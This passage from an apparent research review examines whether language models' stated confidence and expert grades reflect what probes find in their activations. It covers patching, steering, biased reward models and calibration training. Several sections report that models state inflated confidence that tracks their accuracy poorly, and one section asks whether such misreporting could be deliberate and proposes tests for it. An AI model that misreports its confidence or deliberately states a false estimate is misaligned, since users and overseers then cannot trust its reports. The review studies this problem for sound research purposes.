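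For Gemma 3 4B, the order of the options explains most of the effect. In all 14 cases that it got right only in free text, its multiple-choice answer was the letter for "see a doctor in the next few weeks" when the right answer was 24 to 48 hours. When the researchers shuffled which letter went with which option, accuracy rose to 70%, almost the free-text level. Across the shuffles, the model's choices followed the content of the options much more than their position, so it wasn't just favouring one letter.

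The researchers then used sparse autoencoders to find three features per layer that respond to medical text. These features were active on the patient's message but inactive at the last token before the model chose a letter. In the two Gemma models, features that respond most strongly to the multiple-choice instructions accounted for over 91% of the measured direct influence on the choice of letter. A separate tool that describes activations in words gave similar results for Gemma 3 12B. Its descriptions were mainly medical on the message in all 60 cases, but at the last token before the choice they were mainly about the multiple-choice format, with medicine secondary.

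The researchers take this as evidence that format acts when the model selects an answer, not while it reads the case. Part of that conclusion was certain in advance, because the models read from left to right and instructions placed after the message can't change the activations on it. The experiments did find a loss of information at the decision token, but this doesn't explain the format effect, since a probe for emergencies was about equally weak there in both formats (AUROC 0.84 and 0.80 for Gemma 3 12B, for example). Three features that detect medical text in general could also be inactive while other features represent the judgment of urgency. When the researchers edited features linked to the format in Gemma 3 4B, at most 2 of its 60 answers changed.

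### Turning a known probability into words

Most of these studies can't establish what a model has worked out before it answers. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, avoided this problem by stating the probability in the prompt. They gave nine models 100 estimates of the probability of an event, such as a flood or a cancer diagnosis, and asked which of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", best described each one. They also asked the models to choose one of seven phrases for how certain the prediction was.

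A score from 0 to 1 measured whether a model used stronger phrases for higher probabilities, with a penalty for phrases it never used. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, Qwen3-32B 0.78 and Qwen3-4B 0.70, and the other six did worse. GPT-5.4's phrases were also close to published expert definitions, with an average error of 0.08 on the probability scale, compared with 0.24 to 0.41 for the weaker models. None of the models improved when they were given the central probability instead of having to work it out from the 100 estimates.

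The weaker models may therefore choose a poor phrase even when they have the relevant number. Similarly, a model could judge the evidence soundly but choose the wrong grade, such as "low" instead of "moderate". GPT-5.4's result shows that answering in words doesn't always cause such errors.

All nine models scored 0.40 or lower on the phrases for certainty, but this part of the test is less convincing. The researchers varied certainty through a parameter that acts like a sample size, from 50 to 950. Even at 50, the estimates have a standard deviation of at most about 7 percentage points. A model could reasonably never call such a prediction "completely uncertain", but leaving the phrase unused would lower its score. When the researchers scored the phrases against the actual spread of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57.

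The prompts listed the phrases in order but didn't define them. A model that chose "likely" for a probability of 0.55 might have been unable to match words to numbers or used a looser definition than the experts did. Adding the experts' numerical ranges to the prompt would help distinguish these explanations. For evidence grades, researchers could add the GRADE rules.

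## Where inside the model does stated confidence part from likely accuracy?

Researchers have traced stated confidence in an answer through the model more closely than any other grade that models give. Three studies from March and April 2026 looked for the source of this confidence in open models. They show fairly convincingly that particular tokens and components shape stated confidence, and that it follows accuracy only loosely. They give weaker evidence that the models contain a better estimate of their own accuracy than the one they state.

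### Confidence that forms before the prompt asks for it

A model could work out its confidence only when asked for a rating, or it could judge the answer while processing it and retrieve that judgement later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these two possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt gives a trivia question, the model's earlier answer and a line break, and only then asks for one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It ends with "Confidence:", and the model's next token begins the rating.

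The request for a rating comes after the line break, so it can't affect the activations there. If changing those activations changes the rating, the model had already stored something relevant there. The researchers tested this with activation patching:

1. They ran the model normally on 200 questions where its confidence was high, and saved its activations.
2. They ran it again with the answer's token vectors replaced by averages from 100 other questions. The model could no longer tell what the answer was, and its confidence fell to the lowest level.
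3. They repeated the damaged run, but restored the saved activations at one token and one layer.
4. They measured how much of the lost confidence came back:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{damaged}}{\text{normal} - \text{damaged}}$$

Restoring the line break at layer 25 of 62 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. For example, if the damage had lowered confidence from 0.85 to 0.05, this would raise it to about 0.24. Restoring the next token recovered nothing (−1.4%). Restoring the final colon, which the model's output comes directly from, recovered nearly everything, but only after layer 30.

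The activations at the line break might encode the content of the answer rather than a judgement about it. To check, the researchers copied these activations from low-confidence questions into high-confidence ones. The ratings fell more than when they copied activations between two high-confidence questions, so the activations do carry information specific to confidence.

The line break is only one of the places that affect the ratings. When the researchers stopped every later token from drawing on the last token of the answer, 50% of the ratings changed. When they let only the line break draw on it, 20% changed. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, erasing the information at the line break did not change the ratings. The model's written reasoning also contained information about confidence, especially at its end, and the ratings may have drawn on that instead.

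### Does stored confidence contain more than token probabilities?

Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence depends on more than its simplest possible source, the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. Six summaries of these probabilities, such as their average and minimum, together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. The researchers conclude that the model's evaluation of how well the answer fits the question is richer than these probabilities.

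The average token log-probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than Gemma's stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 against 0.71). Even if the stated confidence reflects more than the output probabilities, it didn't predict correctness better than their simple average.

Findings also differ somewhat on when confidence forms. In the trivia test, editing the activations just before the answer had no effect on stated confidence. But *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that activations at this point in the same model contained information about stated confidence. That test used multiple-choice questions, so the model had already seen the possible answers and could begin comparing them.

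### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue that models have a better estimate of their accuracy than the one they state. They had each of three base models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, answer every question 50 times and recorded the share of right answers. They trained a probe to predict this share from the activations at the end of a prompt that asked only for a solution. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy.

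A second probe predicted the confidence that the model stated when asked only for a rating. The researchers compared the two probes' weight vectors using cosine similarity:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\mathbf{w}_1\cdot\mathbf{w}_2}{\lVert\mathbf{w}_1\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{w}_2\rVert}$$

The cosine stayed below 0.04 at every layer, so the two directions were nearly perpendicular, or orthogonal.

As with Tayebi Arasteh's grade and truth directions, the low cosine is not very surprising, because unrelated directions are usually close to perpendicular. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives the standard deviation of the cosine between two random directions as $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.016 to 0.020 for models with 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions. A cosine below 0.04 is therefore roughly what chance would produce. It suggests that the two probes use different directions,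 but not that the model is specially arranged to keep accuracy and confidence apart.

Perpendicular probes can also give the same readings. If two entries of the activation vector are always equal, a probe that reads only the first and a probe that reads only the second have perpendicular weight vectors but identical outputs. In general, the covariance between the outputs is $\mathbf{w}_1^\top \Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_2$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This can be large even when $\mathbf{w}_1\cdot\mathbf{w}_2$ is zero.

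Miao and Ungar therefore ran further tests with ten directions for each property, which are better evidence than the cosine. The ten accuracy directions explained at most 5.6% of the variation in stated confidence. When they removed these directions from the activations, the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power.

The signals for stated confidence and likely accuracy are largely separate in these models. But this would be true of any model whose stated confidence barely follows its accuracy, whatever the reason, so the geometry doesn't establish that the model encodes a better estimate of its accuracy than the one it states. The accuracy probe also uses only the question, before the model has attempted it, so it may be detecting types of problem that are usually hard. A text baseline might do this as well, but Miao and Ungar don't report one.

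### Does solving a problem distort the model's confidence?

In another experiment, Miao and Ungar computed each direction as a difference between average activations, such as the average for high-confidence cases minus the average for low-confidence cases. When the model only rated its confidence, the confidence and accuracy directions were weakly aligned, with a cosine of up to +0.26. When the prompt also asked it to solve the problem, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model wrongly treats signs of effort as signs of success.

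The experiment doesn't support that explanation well. The joint prompt requires the model to give its rating before solving the problem, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Written reasoning therefore couldn't have contaminated the rating. The reversal might instead come from the prompt's different wording, or from the model preparing to solve the problem.

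The +0.26 may also be due to chance. Directions found by subtracting averages tend to align more than random ones, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) measured this effect for two other properties by shuffling the labels 500 times. The cutoff for the top 5% of chance results was a cosine between 0.30 and 0.50, depending on the model. The +0.26 falls below that range, while the −0.63 is probably a real effect. Confirming this would require the same test on Miao and Ungar's data.

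### Steering the stated number towards the probe's estimate

Miao and Ungar used their two directions to correct the model's stated confidence. They first used the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of solving a problem, and calibrated this estimate with a curve fitted to separate validation questions. They then steered the model along the confidence direction until its stated confidence matched the calibrated estimate.

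To choose the steering strength, they measured how much each strength changes the model's average confidence. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a strength of −0.5 lowered Qwen's average confidence from 66% to about 36%. A problem that the probe gave a 36% chance of being solved would get a strength of about −0.5. The model solves the problem in a separate run without steering, so the method doesn't affect its answers.

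The table shows calibration error on MATH, in percentage points.

| Model | Original stated confidence | Steered confidence | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 3.3 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 | 3.4 times |

These gains are large, but much of the calibration happens outside the model. The researchers already have a calibrated estimate after the first step and could display it directly. Steering makes the model repeat that estimate, and each steered figure is an average of 50 ratings. Miao and Ungar don't compare their method with displaying the probe's estimate or relabelling the original ratings, so it's unclear what steering adds.

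Like the rating vector that Feldhus and colleagues used, this steering may just make high or low numbers more likely. *The Value Axis* (2026) reports a useful control for this. Researchers steered a Qwen3 model along a direction meant to track whether it was on course to solve a problem, then asked it whether a partial solution would turn out correct. Positive steering produced more "yes" answers, but fewer when they inverted the question, so the direction didn't simply favour the word "yes".

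### Components that raise confidence in wrong answers

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that make models confident when they are wrong. They mainly studied two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each model answered factual questions and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99.

For each wrong answer, the researchers made a second version of the conversation with the correct answer instead. In each version, they measured how much more likely the model was to give a high rating (70 to 99) than a low one (0 to 30), and they kept the cases where the correct answer sharply lowered the relative likelihood of a high rating. They then estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the difference between the two versions, much as Feldhus and colleagues did for ratings of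 text.

In Qwen, most of the top components were MLP blocks (the parts of a layer that process each token separately) in the last third of the network. In Llama, they included two attention heads near the middle and several later MLP blocks. Most of the top ten appeared across datasets. Removing 3,000 connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings.

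A further test with Qwen suggests that these components do not suppress a warning that the answer is wrong. In one example, the model had answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, and the researchers tried four replacements. The last column averages over many questions.

| Replacement | Example | Change in preference for high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Politician | −8.50 |
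| Correct answer in other words | Political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | Priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase | Board game | −8.68 |

Replacing the model's answer with another lowered confidence by about the same amount, whether or not the new answer was correct. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the components reflect confidence in what the model said, largely regardless of whether it is correct. However, they had selected cases in which the model preferred its own answer to the correct one. In another group of wrong answers, substituting the correct answer raised confidence, and the ten most important components were all different from those in the first group. Other parts of the model may therefore respond to correctness.

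The researchers then tried to correct the models' confidence by editing the top ten components, either replacing their activations with an average or steering them away from overconfidence. The table shows the calibration error after the better edit. For comparison, the last column gives the error after Platt scaling, which relabels the stated confidence.

| Model and dataset | Original | Best edit | Platt scaling |
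|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.018 | 0.008 |
| Llama, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.036 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
| Qwen, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.103 | 0.016 |

Relabelling did better in all four cases. Zhao and colleagues say they wanted to confirm what the components do, not to beat existing methods, and the results confirm that these components strongly affect the stated number.

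The edits may also have made confidence less informative. When the researchers increased steering strength for Llama on PopQA from 0.5 to 0.6, calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.020, but the Brier score worsened from 0.146 to 0.161. Since the Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, the ratings probably became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Do the three accounts agree?

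| | Kumaran and colleagues | Miao and Ungar | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | Gemma 3 27B | Three base models, 7–8B | Two instruction-tuned models, 3B |
| When the model rates its confidence | After answering | Before attempting the problem | After answering |
| Where the evidence points | Line break after the answer, then the final colon | Directions at the end of the prompt | Mostly middle and late layers at the final token |
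| Link between confidence and correctness | Moderate (AUROC 0.71) | Weak | Weak, in selected wrong answers |

The locations are compatible, because a model could store a judgement just after its answer and later components could then turn it into an inflated number. But Miao and Ungar asked models to rate their chance of solving a problem they hadn't attempted, so the models had no answer to evaluate. The result therefore can't show where the process Kumaran and colleagues describe goes wrong.

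The studies disagree more about what stated confidence represents, but a follow-up to the patching study could reconcile them. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions, rate their confidence, and then decide whether to show each answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by 0.16 in AUROC on average. Confidence that tracks this decision could involve a detailed evaluation of the answer, as in the patching study, and still poorly predict whether the answer is right, as in the other two studies.

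In Gemma 4 31B, probes on the activations just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but the answer's correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. The correctness probe did about as well as a classifier that used only the model's stated confidence and the probability of its answer. This result therefore provides no evidence that the activations contain a better estimate of accuracy than the outputs do.

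Results from other models complicate this account. Ghosh and colleagues also let small Qwen2.5 models pass on questions, with a penalty for wrong answers. The models' stated confidence from 0 to 100 had almost no relation to whether they answered (rank correlation −0.07), and confidence stated with five verbal labels was only slightly more predictive (0.25). When the models stated a confidence of 90 or more, they passed 27% of the time. The numbers were nearly always high, which limits any correlation, but these models' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they would commit to an answer.

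The link between a stored judgement and the rating also seems to vary between models. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) found confidence directions using three rating scales. In the middle and later layers, all three directions worked about equally well for steering ratings from 0 to 9, which suggests that the representation doesn't depend on the scale. Yet in Ghosh and colleagues' small models, confidence stated as a number barely correlated with confidence stated as a label (0.13).

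The best evidence that a model can use an internal accuracy signal comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*. They had Qwen3-4B solve maths problems and then asked it whether it was confident, yes or no. It answered "yes" 97.5% of the time. When a probe flagged a confident answer as likely to be wrong, the researchers adjusted the strength of attention heads in the next four layers.

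The best version of the method changed 63% of the mistaken "yes" ratings to "no" and only 5% of the correct ones. It reduced calibration error from 21.9 to 9.2 points and, unlike recalibration, also improved discrimination, raising AUROC from 0.665 to 0.911. Simply steering the model had almost no effect. The method worked less well on Gemma3-4B, where the best AUROC was 0.821, up from 0.768.

This shows that the researchers could recover information about correctness and make the stated answer reflect it. But they trained both the probe and the adjustments on problems with known answers. As with Miao and Ungar's method, they could have reported the probe's reading directly, and the experiment doesn't show that the unmodified model had formed a judgement that it didn't express.

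### From self-confidence to grading evidence

These findings may not apply to expert grades. The components that Zhao and colleagues describe respond to whether an answer is the model's own. A claim about a treatment comes from someone else, so these components may have nothing to respond to until the model has chosen a grade. Even then, the model's confidence in its grade is different from the strength of the evidence for the claim.

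The label for the accuracy signal is how often the model's own attempts succeed, so the signal may partly reflect how familiar or difficult a question is. A GRADE rating instead depends on how researchers ran the trials and on conventions the model may not know. Consistent with this difference, steering readily changes stated confidence, but similar attempts gave no clear benefit for evidence grades and mixed results for triage.

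Researchers could use patching to test whether models also judge evidence before a prompt asks for a grade. They could give a model a trial report followed by a line break and a request for a GRADE rating. They would then damage the passages on randomisation and missing data, restore the original activations at the line break, and see whether the original rating returned. They would also need to swap the line-break activations between reports with different ratings, to check that these encoded a judgement about the evidence and not just the report's content.

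## Do training incentives cause the gap, and can training remove it?

Some kinds of training inflate the confidence a model states, and training with a better reward can correct much of that. But base models, which have had none of this training, also misstate their confidence, sometimes by more than tuned models do.

### What each reward encourages

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, each answer gets a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Suppose the model also states a confidence $c$, and its true chance of being right is $p$. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the expected reward is $p$ whatever confidence the model states, so this reward does not push $c$ towards $p$.

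Now suppose that raters prefer confident text, which adds a bonus of $bc$ to the reward. The expected reward is then $p + bc$, which rises with $c$, so the best policy is to state 100% for every answer.

A squared-error penalty changes this. The model loses $(1-c)^2$ when it is right and $c^2$ when it is wrong, so

$$E = p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2, \qquad \frac{dE}{dc} = 2p(1-c) - 2(1-p)c = 2(p-c)$$

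The expected reward rises with $c$ until $c = p$, then falls. A model with a 70% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.49 by stating 70% and 0.40 by stating 100%.

If the reward includes both the penalty and the raters' bonus, the peak moves to $c = p + b/2$, capped at 1. A mild preference for confidence would therefore raise the confidence of most answers by the same amount, which harms calibration but largely preserves the ranking of answers. Without the penalty, every answer gets the same confidence, so discrimination disappears.

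The reward for correctness is also necessary. At $c = p$ the full reward is worth $p^2$, so the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With the penalty alone, it could earn a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, warn that earlier methods, which trained only for calibration, carried this risk.

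This argument applies to a model's confidence in its own answers. When a model grades the evidence for someone else's claim, training usually doesn't reward or penalize it for how well its grade matches an expert panel's. Training could still affect these grades indirectly, for example if learning to sound confident also made the model grade more generously.

### Reward models that prefer confidence

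Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to predict which one they prefer, and developers train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models score a response higher just because it states more confidence. They added a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy of a response and a score of 0 to 3 to another. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when the response was bad.

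The effect on trained models is less consistent. Leng and colleagues describe ordinary preference training as harmful to calibration, but with Llama 3 8B it reduced the calibration error of stated confidence in 9 of 12 comparisons (six datasets, each with and without written reasoning). The prompts in that training didn't ask for confidence, so responses rarely included a confidence score for the reward model to reward. When a quarter of the single-turn prompts did ask for one, calibration error was higher than after ordinary training in 9 of the 12 comparisons, as the derivation predicts. On direct answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the error was 0.46 before preference training, 0.43 after the ordinary version and 0.55 after the version that asked for confidence. Results for Mistral 7B were more mixed.

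In the cleanest test, the researchers changed only the reward model. They retrained it to reward high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones, then repeated the training in which they asked the models for their confidence. Calibration error fell in all 12 comparisons with direct answers, six for each model. For Llama on TruthfulQA, it fell from 0.55 to 0.40. This is good evidence that biased reward models inflate stated confidence. However, AUROC stayed below 0.62 in all 12, so the corrected reward did little to make stated confidence distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

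### Base models misstate their confidence too

The gap should be small in base models if training causes it. The largest comparison seems to support this. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked 30 open models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on eight classification tasks. The average calibration error was 0.287 for instruction-tuned models and 0.191 for base models.

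But the prompts for base models included two worked examples with confidence scores, while the prompts for tuned models included only instructions about the format. The study's own tests show that the scores in such examples affect the scores models give. Smaller base models also tended to answer 8 or 10 almost regardless of the question. Zhang and colleagues call their analysis diagnostic and don't claim to have found which part of training produces the difference.

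A smaller study, *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026), suggests the opposite. It compared the base and tuned versions of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of multiple-choice questions. The table shows calibration error in percentage points, averaged over the study's nine results.

| Source of confidence | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
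| Stated confidence | 31 | 25 |
| Probability of the chosen answer | 5 | 13 |

Tuning raised stated confidence in all nine cases, which reduced the calibration error in six of them because the base models were often underconfident. For example, on one set of questions, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B was right 85% of the time but stated an average confidence of 27%. Tuning also reduced the difference between the two rows from 26 points to 12, partly because it made the answer probabilities worse.

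A likely reason is that base models learn to predict text under a logarithmic penalty. Like the squared error, this penalty is smallest when the probabilities match the true frequencies. It applies to the probability of each token, so it can calibrate the probability a model assigns to an answer such as "B", but it doesn't tie the number a model writes, such as "80%", to how often the model is right. Base models therefore have no incentive to state their confidence accurately, even before anyone adds an incentive to overstate it. The three models in which Miao and Ungar found almost unrelated directions for accuracy and stated confidence were also base models.

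Later training clearly affects the token probabilities, but not uniformly. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed one 8-billion-parameter Llama model through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on checkable answers. By the end, errors made with high token confidence were 13.7 times as common as in the base model. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while preference training on the same data worsened calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight pairs of base and tuned models using an approximate confidence measure. The tuned model was worse calibrated than its base model in five pairs and better calibrated in three.

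### Rewarding accurate confidence

If a missing incentive causes the gap, adding one should help. Damani and colleagues added the squared-error reward derived above and called the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and then states a confidence. They trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and made many of the questions hard to answer by removing some of the necessary paragraphs.

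The table compares RLCR with training on correctness alone. The probe and the answer probability come from the model trained on correctness alone. The last two columns are averages over six datasets not used in training.

| Source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | AUROC, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
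| Correctness reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Correctness reward, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The second row is what we would expect if the model stated about 100% confidence in every answer. With 63% of its answers correct, its calibration error would be 0.37 and its AUROC 0.50. The correctness reward did not penalize this overconfidence. But the base model was already very overconfident, and its calibration error was even larger because it got fewer answers right.

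RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on the training task with little loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the extra analysis. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty in the same way reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Zhang and colleagues also found that prompting models to base their stated confidence on their internal probabilities brought no significant improvement.

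RLCR may have brought out information the model already had, taught it to estimate its accuracy, or done both. On the training task, the correctness-trained model's stated confidence was at chance, but its answer probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72, so the information needed to rank its answers was available at the output. RLCR's stated confidence ranked answers no better than those probabilities did. On the other datasets, it ranked them better (0.68 against 0.60), so RLCR probably also taught the model something.

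RLCR's stated confidence also beat the probe, but the probe used only the last layer, and probes on middle layers often do better. On maths problems, RLCR's AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.78 for a separate language model fine-tuned to predict whether each answer was right. On general questions outside the training task, RLCR's calibration error was 0.21, which is still large.

### Separating the two rewards

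Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that rewarding accuracy and calibration together creates a conflict. Right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so making right answers more likely also raises average confidence. In a model that is already overconfident, this works against calibration. But their proof leaves out the rise in accuracy, which by itself narrows the difference between confidence and accuracy.

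DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization) applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer in each response, and a separate calibration reward only to the confidence score. The calibration reward is the negative distance between the stated confidence and a target. The target combines whether this answer was right with the share of eight attempts at the same question that were right.

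The share of attempts matters because the reward uses absolute rather than squared distance. If the target were only 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the expected reward would have a slope of $2p - 1$ with respect to stated confidence, where $p$ is the probability of being right. The best confidence would then be 100% whenever $p$ is above one half and 0% whenever it is below.

The table shows the results for stated confidence in Qwen3-8B, averaged over five sets of maths problems.

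| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Correctness reward | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

Training on correctness alone lowered the calibration error here too, because accuracy rose. But it reduced AUROC from 0.61 to 0.53, so stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On one competition set, AIME 2024, DCPO reached an AUROC of 0.91.

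Ma and colleagues present RLCR's lower accuracy as evidence of the conflict. This evidence is weak in maths, where RLCR was more accurate than the correctness reward on three of the five sets and less accurate on two, which contain only 30 problems each. It is stronger in programming, where RLCR was less accurate on all three benchmarks, by 5 points on one.

Sarfati and colleagues used the DCPO recipe to retrain Qwen3-8B for their test on competition maths, and a probe still had an advantage after the training. The probe's lead in AUROC over the best score from the model's output was 0.143 for the original model (95% interval 0.090 to 0.197) and 0.064 for the retrained one (0.023 to 0.109). The gap probably shrank, although the intervals overlap slightly. The best output score in both cases was the probability of the response's tokens, so the retrained model's stated confidence trailed the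 probe by at least 0.064.

How a model states confidence before reinforcement learning also limits how much the training can improve it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared five reinforcement learning methods, including RLCR and DCPO. All five achieved better calibration and discrimination when the researchers first fine-tuned the model to state calibrated confidence. One possible reason is that the reward can rarely reinforce low confidence if the model almost never states it.

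### A failed experiment and its rescue

An experiment on Gemma 3 4B in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) shows how much the examples matter. Cacioli registered the plan and success criteria before the main test. The model gave its highest confidence level to 97.7% of trivia answers, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55. Probes reached 0.81 on the last layer and 0.84 on a middle layer, so there was a large gap to close.

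Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and turned the number of right answers into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then fine-tuned the model only on questions where its most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it wrong answers. This removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low targets. The model therefore learned to state 95% almost every time. AUROC fell to 0.51, accuracy fell by 7.6 points, and the experiment failed by its own criteria.

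Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.77, close to the last-layer probe's. A control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at chance (0.50), so the improvement depended on the targets, not just practice with the format.

This is the most direct demonstration that fine-tuning can bring a model's stated confidence close to what a probe recovers. But the experiment was not part of the registered plan, and it used one model and one training run. Accuracy again fell by 7.5 points, so the model was no longer giving the same answers. The model stated only two confidence values, 5% and 95%, almost equally often. Answers given 5% were right 22% of the time and answers given 95% were right 77% of the time, a calibration error of about 0.18. The improvement in discrimination transferred only weakly to MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, where AUROC rose from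 0.54 to 0.62.

The fine-tuning targets came from counting the right answers among the model's samples, which requires an answer key. The fine-tuning therefore supplied outside information, just as training a probe does, although the paper describes the targets as coming from the model's own sampling and not from an external source of truth. It could have taught the model which kinds of question it usually gets wrong.

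### Predicting later confidence from earlier activations

The method in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) estimates whether a model will answer correctly, but doesn't change what the model states. Kale first trained a probe to predict whether each answer was right, using five open models' activations after they had answered. Kale then trained a second predictor to reproduce the probe's estimates from activations recorded before the model answered. This would let a developer estimate reliability without generating a full answer.

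On factual questions, an ordinary probe on the earlier activations had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.73 for the new predictor and 0.76 for the later probe. For maths, the figures were 0.63, 0.65 and 0.67. When both were trained on only 25 examples, the new predictor was also better calibrated than the ordinary early probe. However, the new predictor had an advantage in that comparison, because the later probe that supplied its targets had learned from the full training set.

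The language models' weights and stated confidence did not change. The results therefore add to the evidence that accuracy can be recovered from activations, but they can't show whether a better incentive would make a model report it.

### The missing test on expert grades

None of these experiments trained a model to state an expert grade that a probe had already recovered from it. The closest evidence is from the earlier comparisons with equal labels, where a fine-tuned model nearly matched a probe on suicide risk and fine-tuned judges beat probes on average. These results show that training can produce good stated grades, but the models may have learned the grading from the labels rather than learned to state what they already encoded.

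The number of labels needed to close the gap could help separate these explanations. Researchers could fine-tune a model on GRADE ratings, starting with a few dozen and adding more. If the model already encodes the ratings and only maps them to the wrong words, a few dozen should be enough to make its stated grades as accurate as the probe's, including on medical topics outside the training data. If the model has to learn how to grade, its performance should improve more slowly and transfer less well. The test would also need a text baseline trained on the same labels, because a rule based on wording can also be learned from few labels.

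### Is the misreporting deliberate?

A model can misreport its confidence simply because its training never tied the number it states to its accuracy. The misreporting would be deliberate if the model had a better estimate but stated a different one to serve some goal. Either explanation is compatible with a probe that predicts accuracy better than the stated confidence does. Successful retraining wouldn't distinguish them either, because a new reward could correct either problem.

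The studies of training address only the first possibility. Leng and colleagues found a preference for confident text, which would inflate a model's numbers whether or not the model represented the truth. Damani and colleagues changed the reward, as did Ma and colleagues, but neither group tested whether the overconfident models had been using a more accurate estimate for anything else.

To test for deliberate misreporting, researchers would need to vary the incentive to misreport. For example, they could tell the model in some prompts that a high rating will get its answer accepted, and in others that an expert will check every rating. If the stated confidence changed while a probe's estimate and the answers stayed the same, that would suggest deliberate misreporting but not prove it, because a model can also learn to write more confidently in some contexts without representing its own accuracy.

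## Could a probe's reading replace the model's own report?

Nobody has shown that a probe's reading can replace the grade a model states on an expert scale. The closest attempt is Tayebi Arasteh's flag for weakly supported medical claims, but a classifier that uses only the text does about as well. Probes are already good enough for some other jobs. Anthropic and Google DeepMind run them on live traffic to pick out the few conversations that a slower, more accurate system should check.

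### Building a flag for weak evidence

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise research and wants a warning beside claims that rest on weak evidence. It could build one like this:

1. Reviewers grade a few thousand claims under one rulebook, drawn from the sources that the system will actually meet. Two reviewers grade some of the claims independently, so the hospital knows how often its own experts agree.
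2. An engineer runs the claims through the model, saves the activations and trains a probe, keeping some sources aside for testing.
3. The engineer calibrates the probe on further labelled claims. If 60% of the claims with a score of 0.8 turn out to be weak, the system should display 60%.
4. The hospital chooses two thresholds. Claims above the upper one get a warning, claims below the lower one don't, and those in between go to a person.
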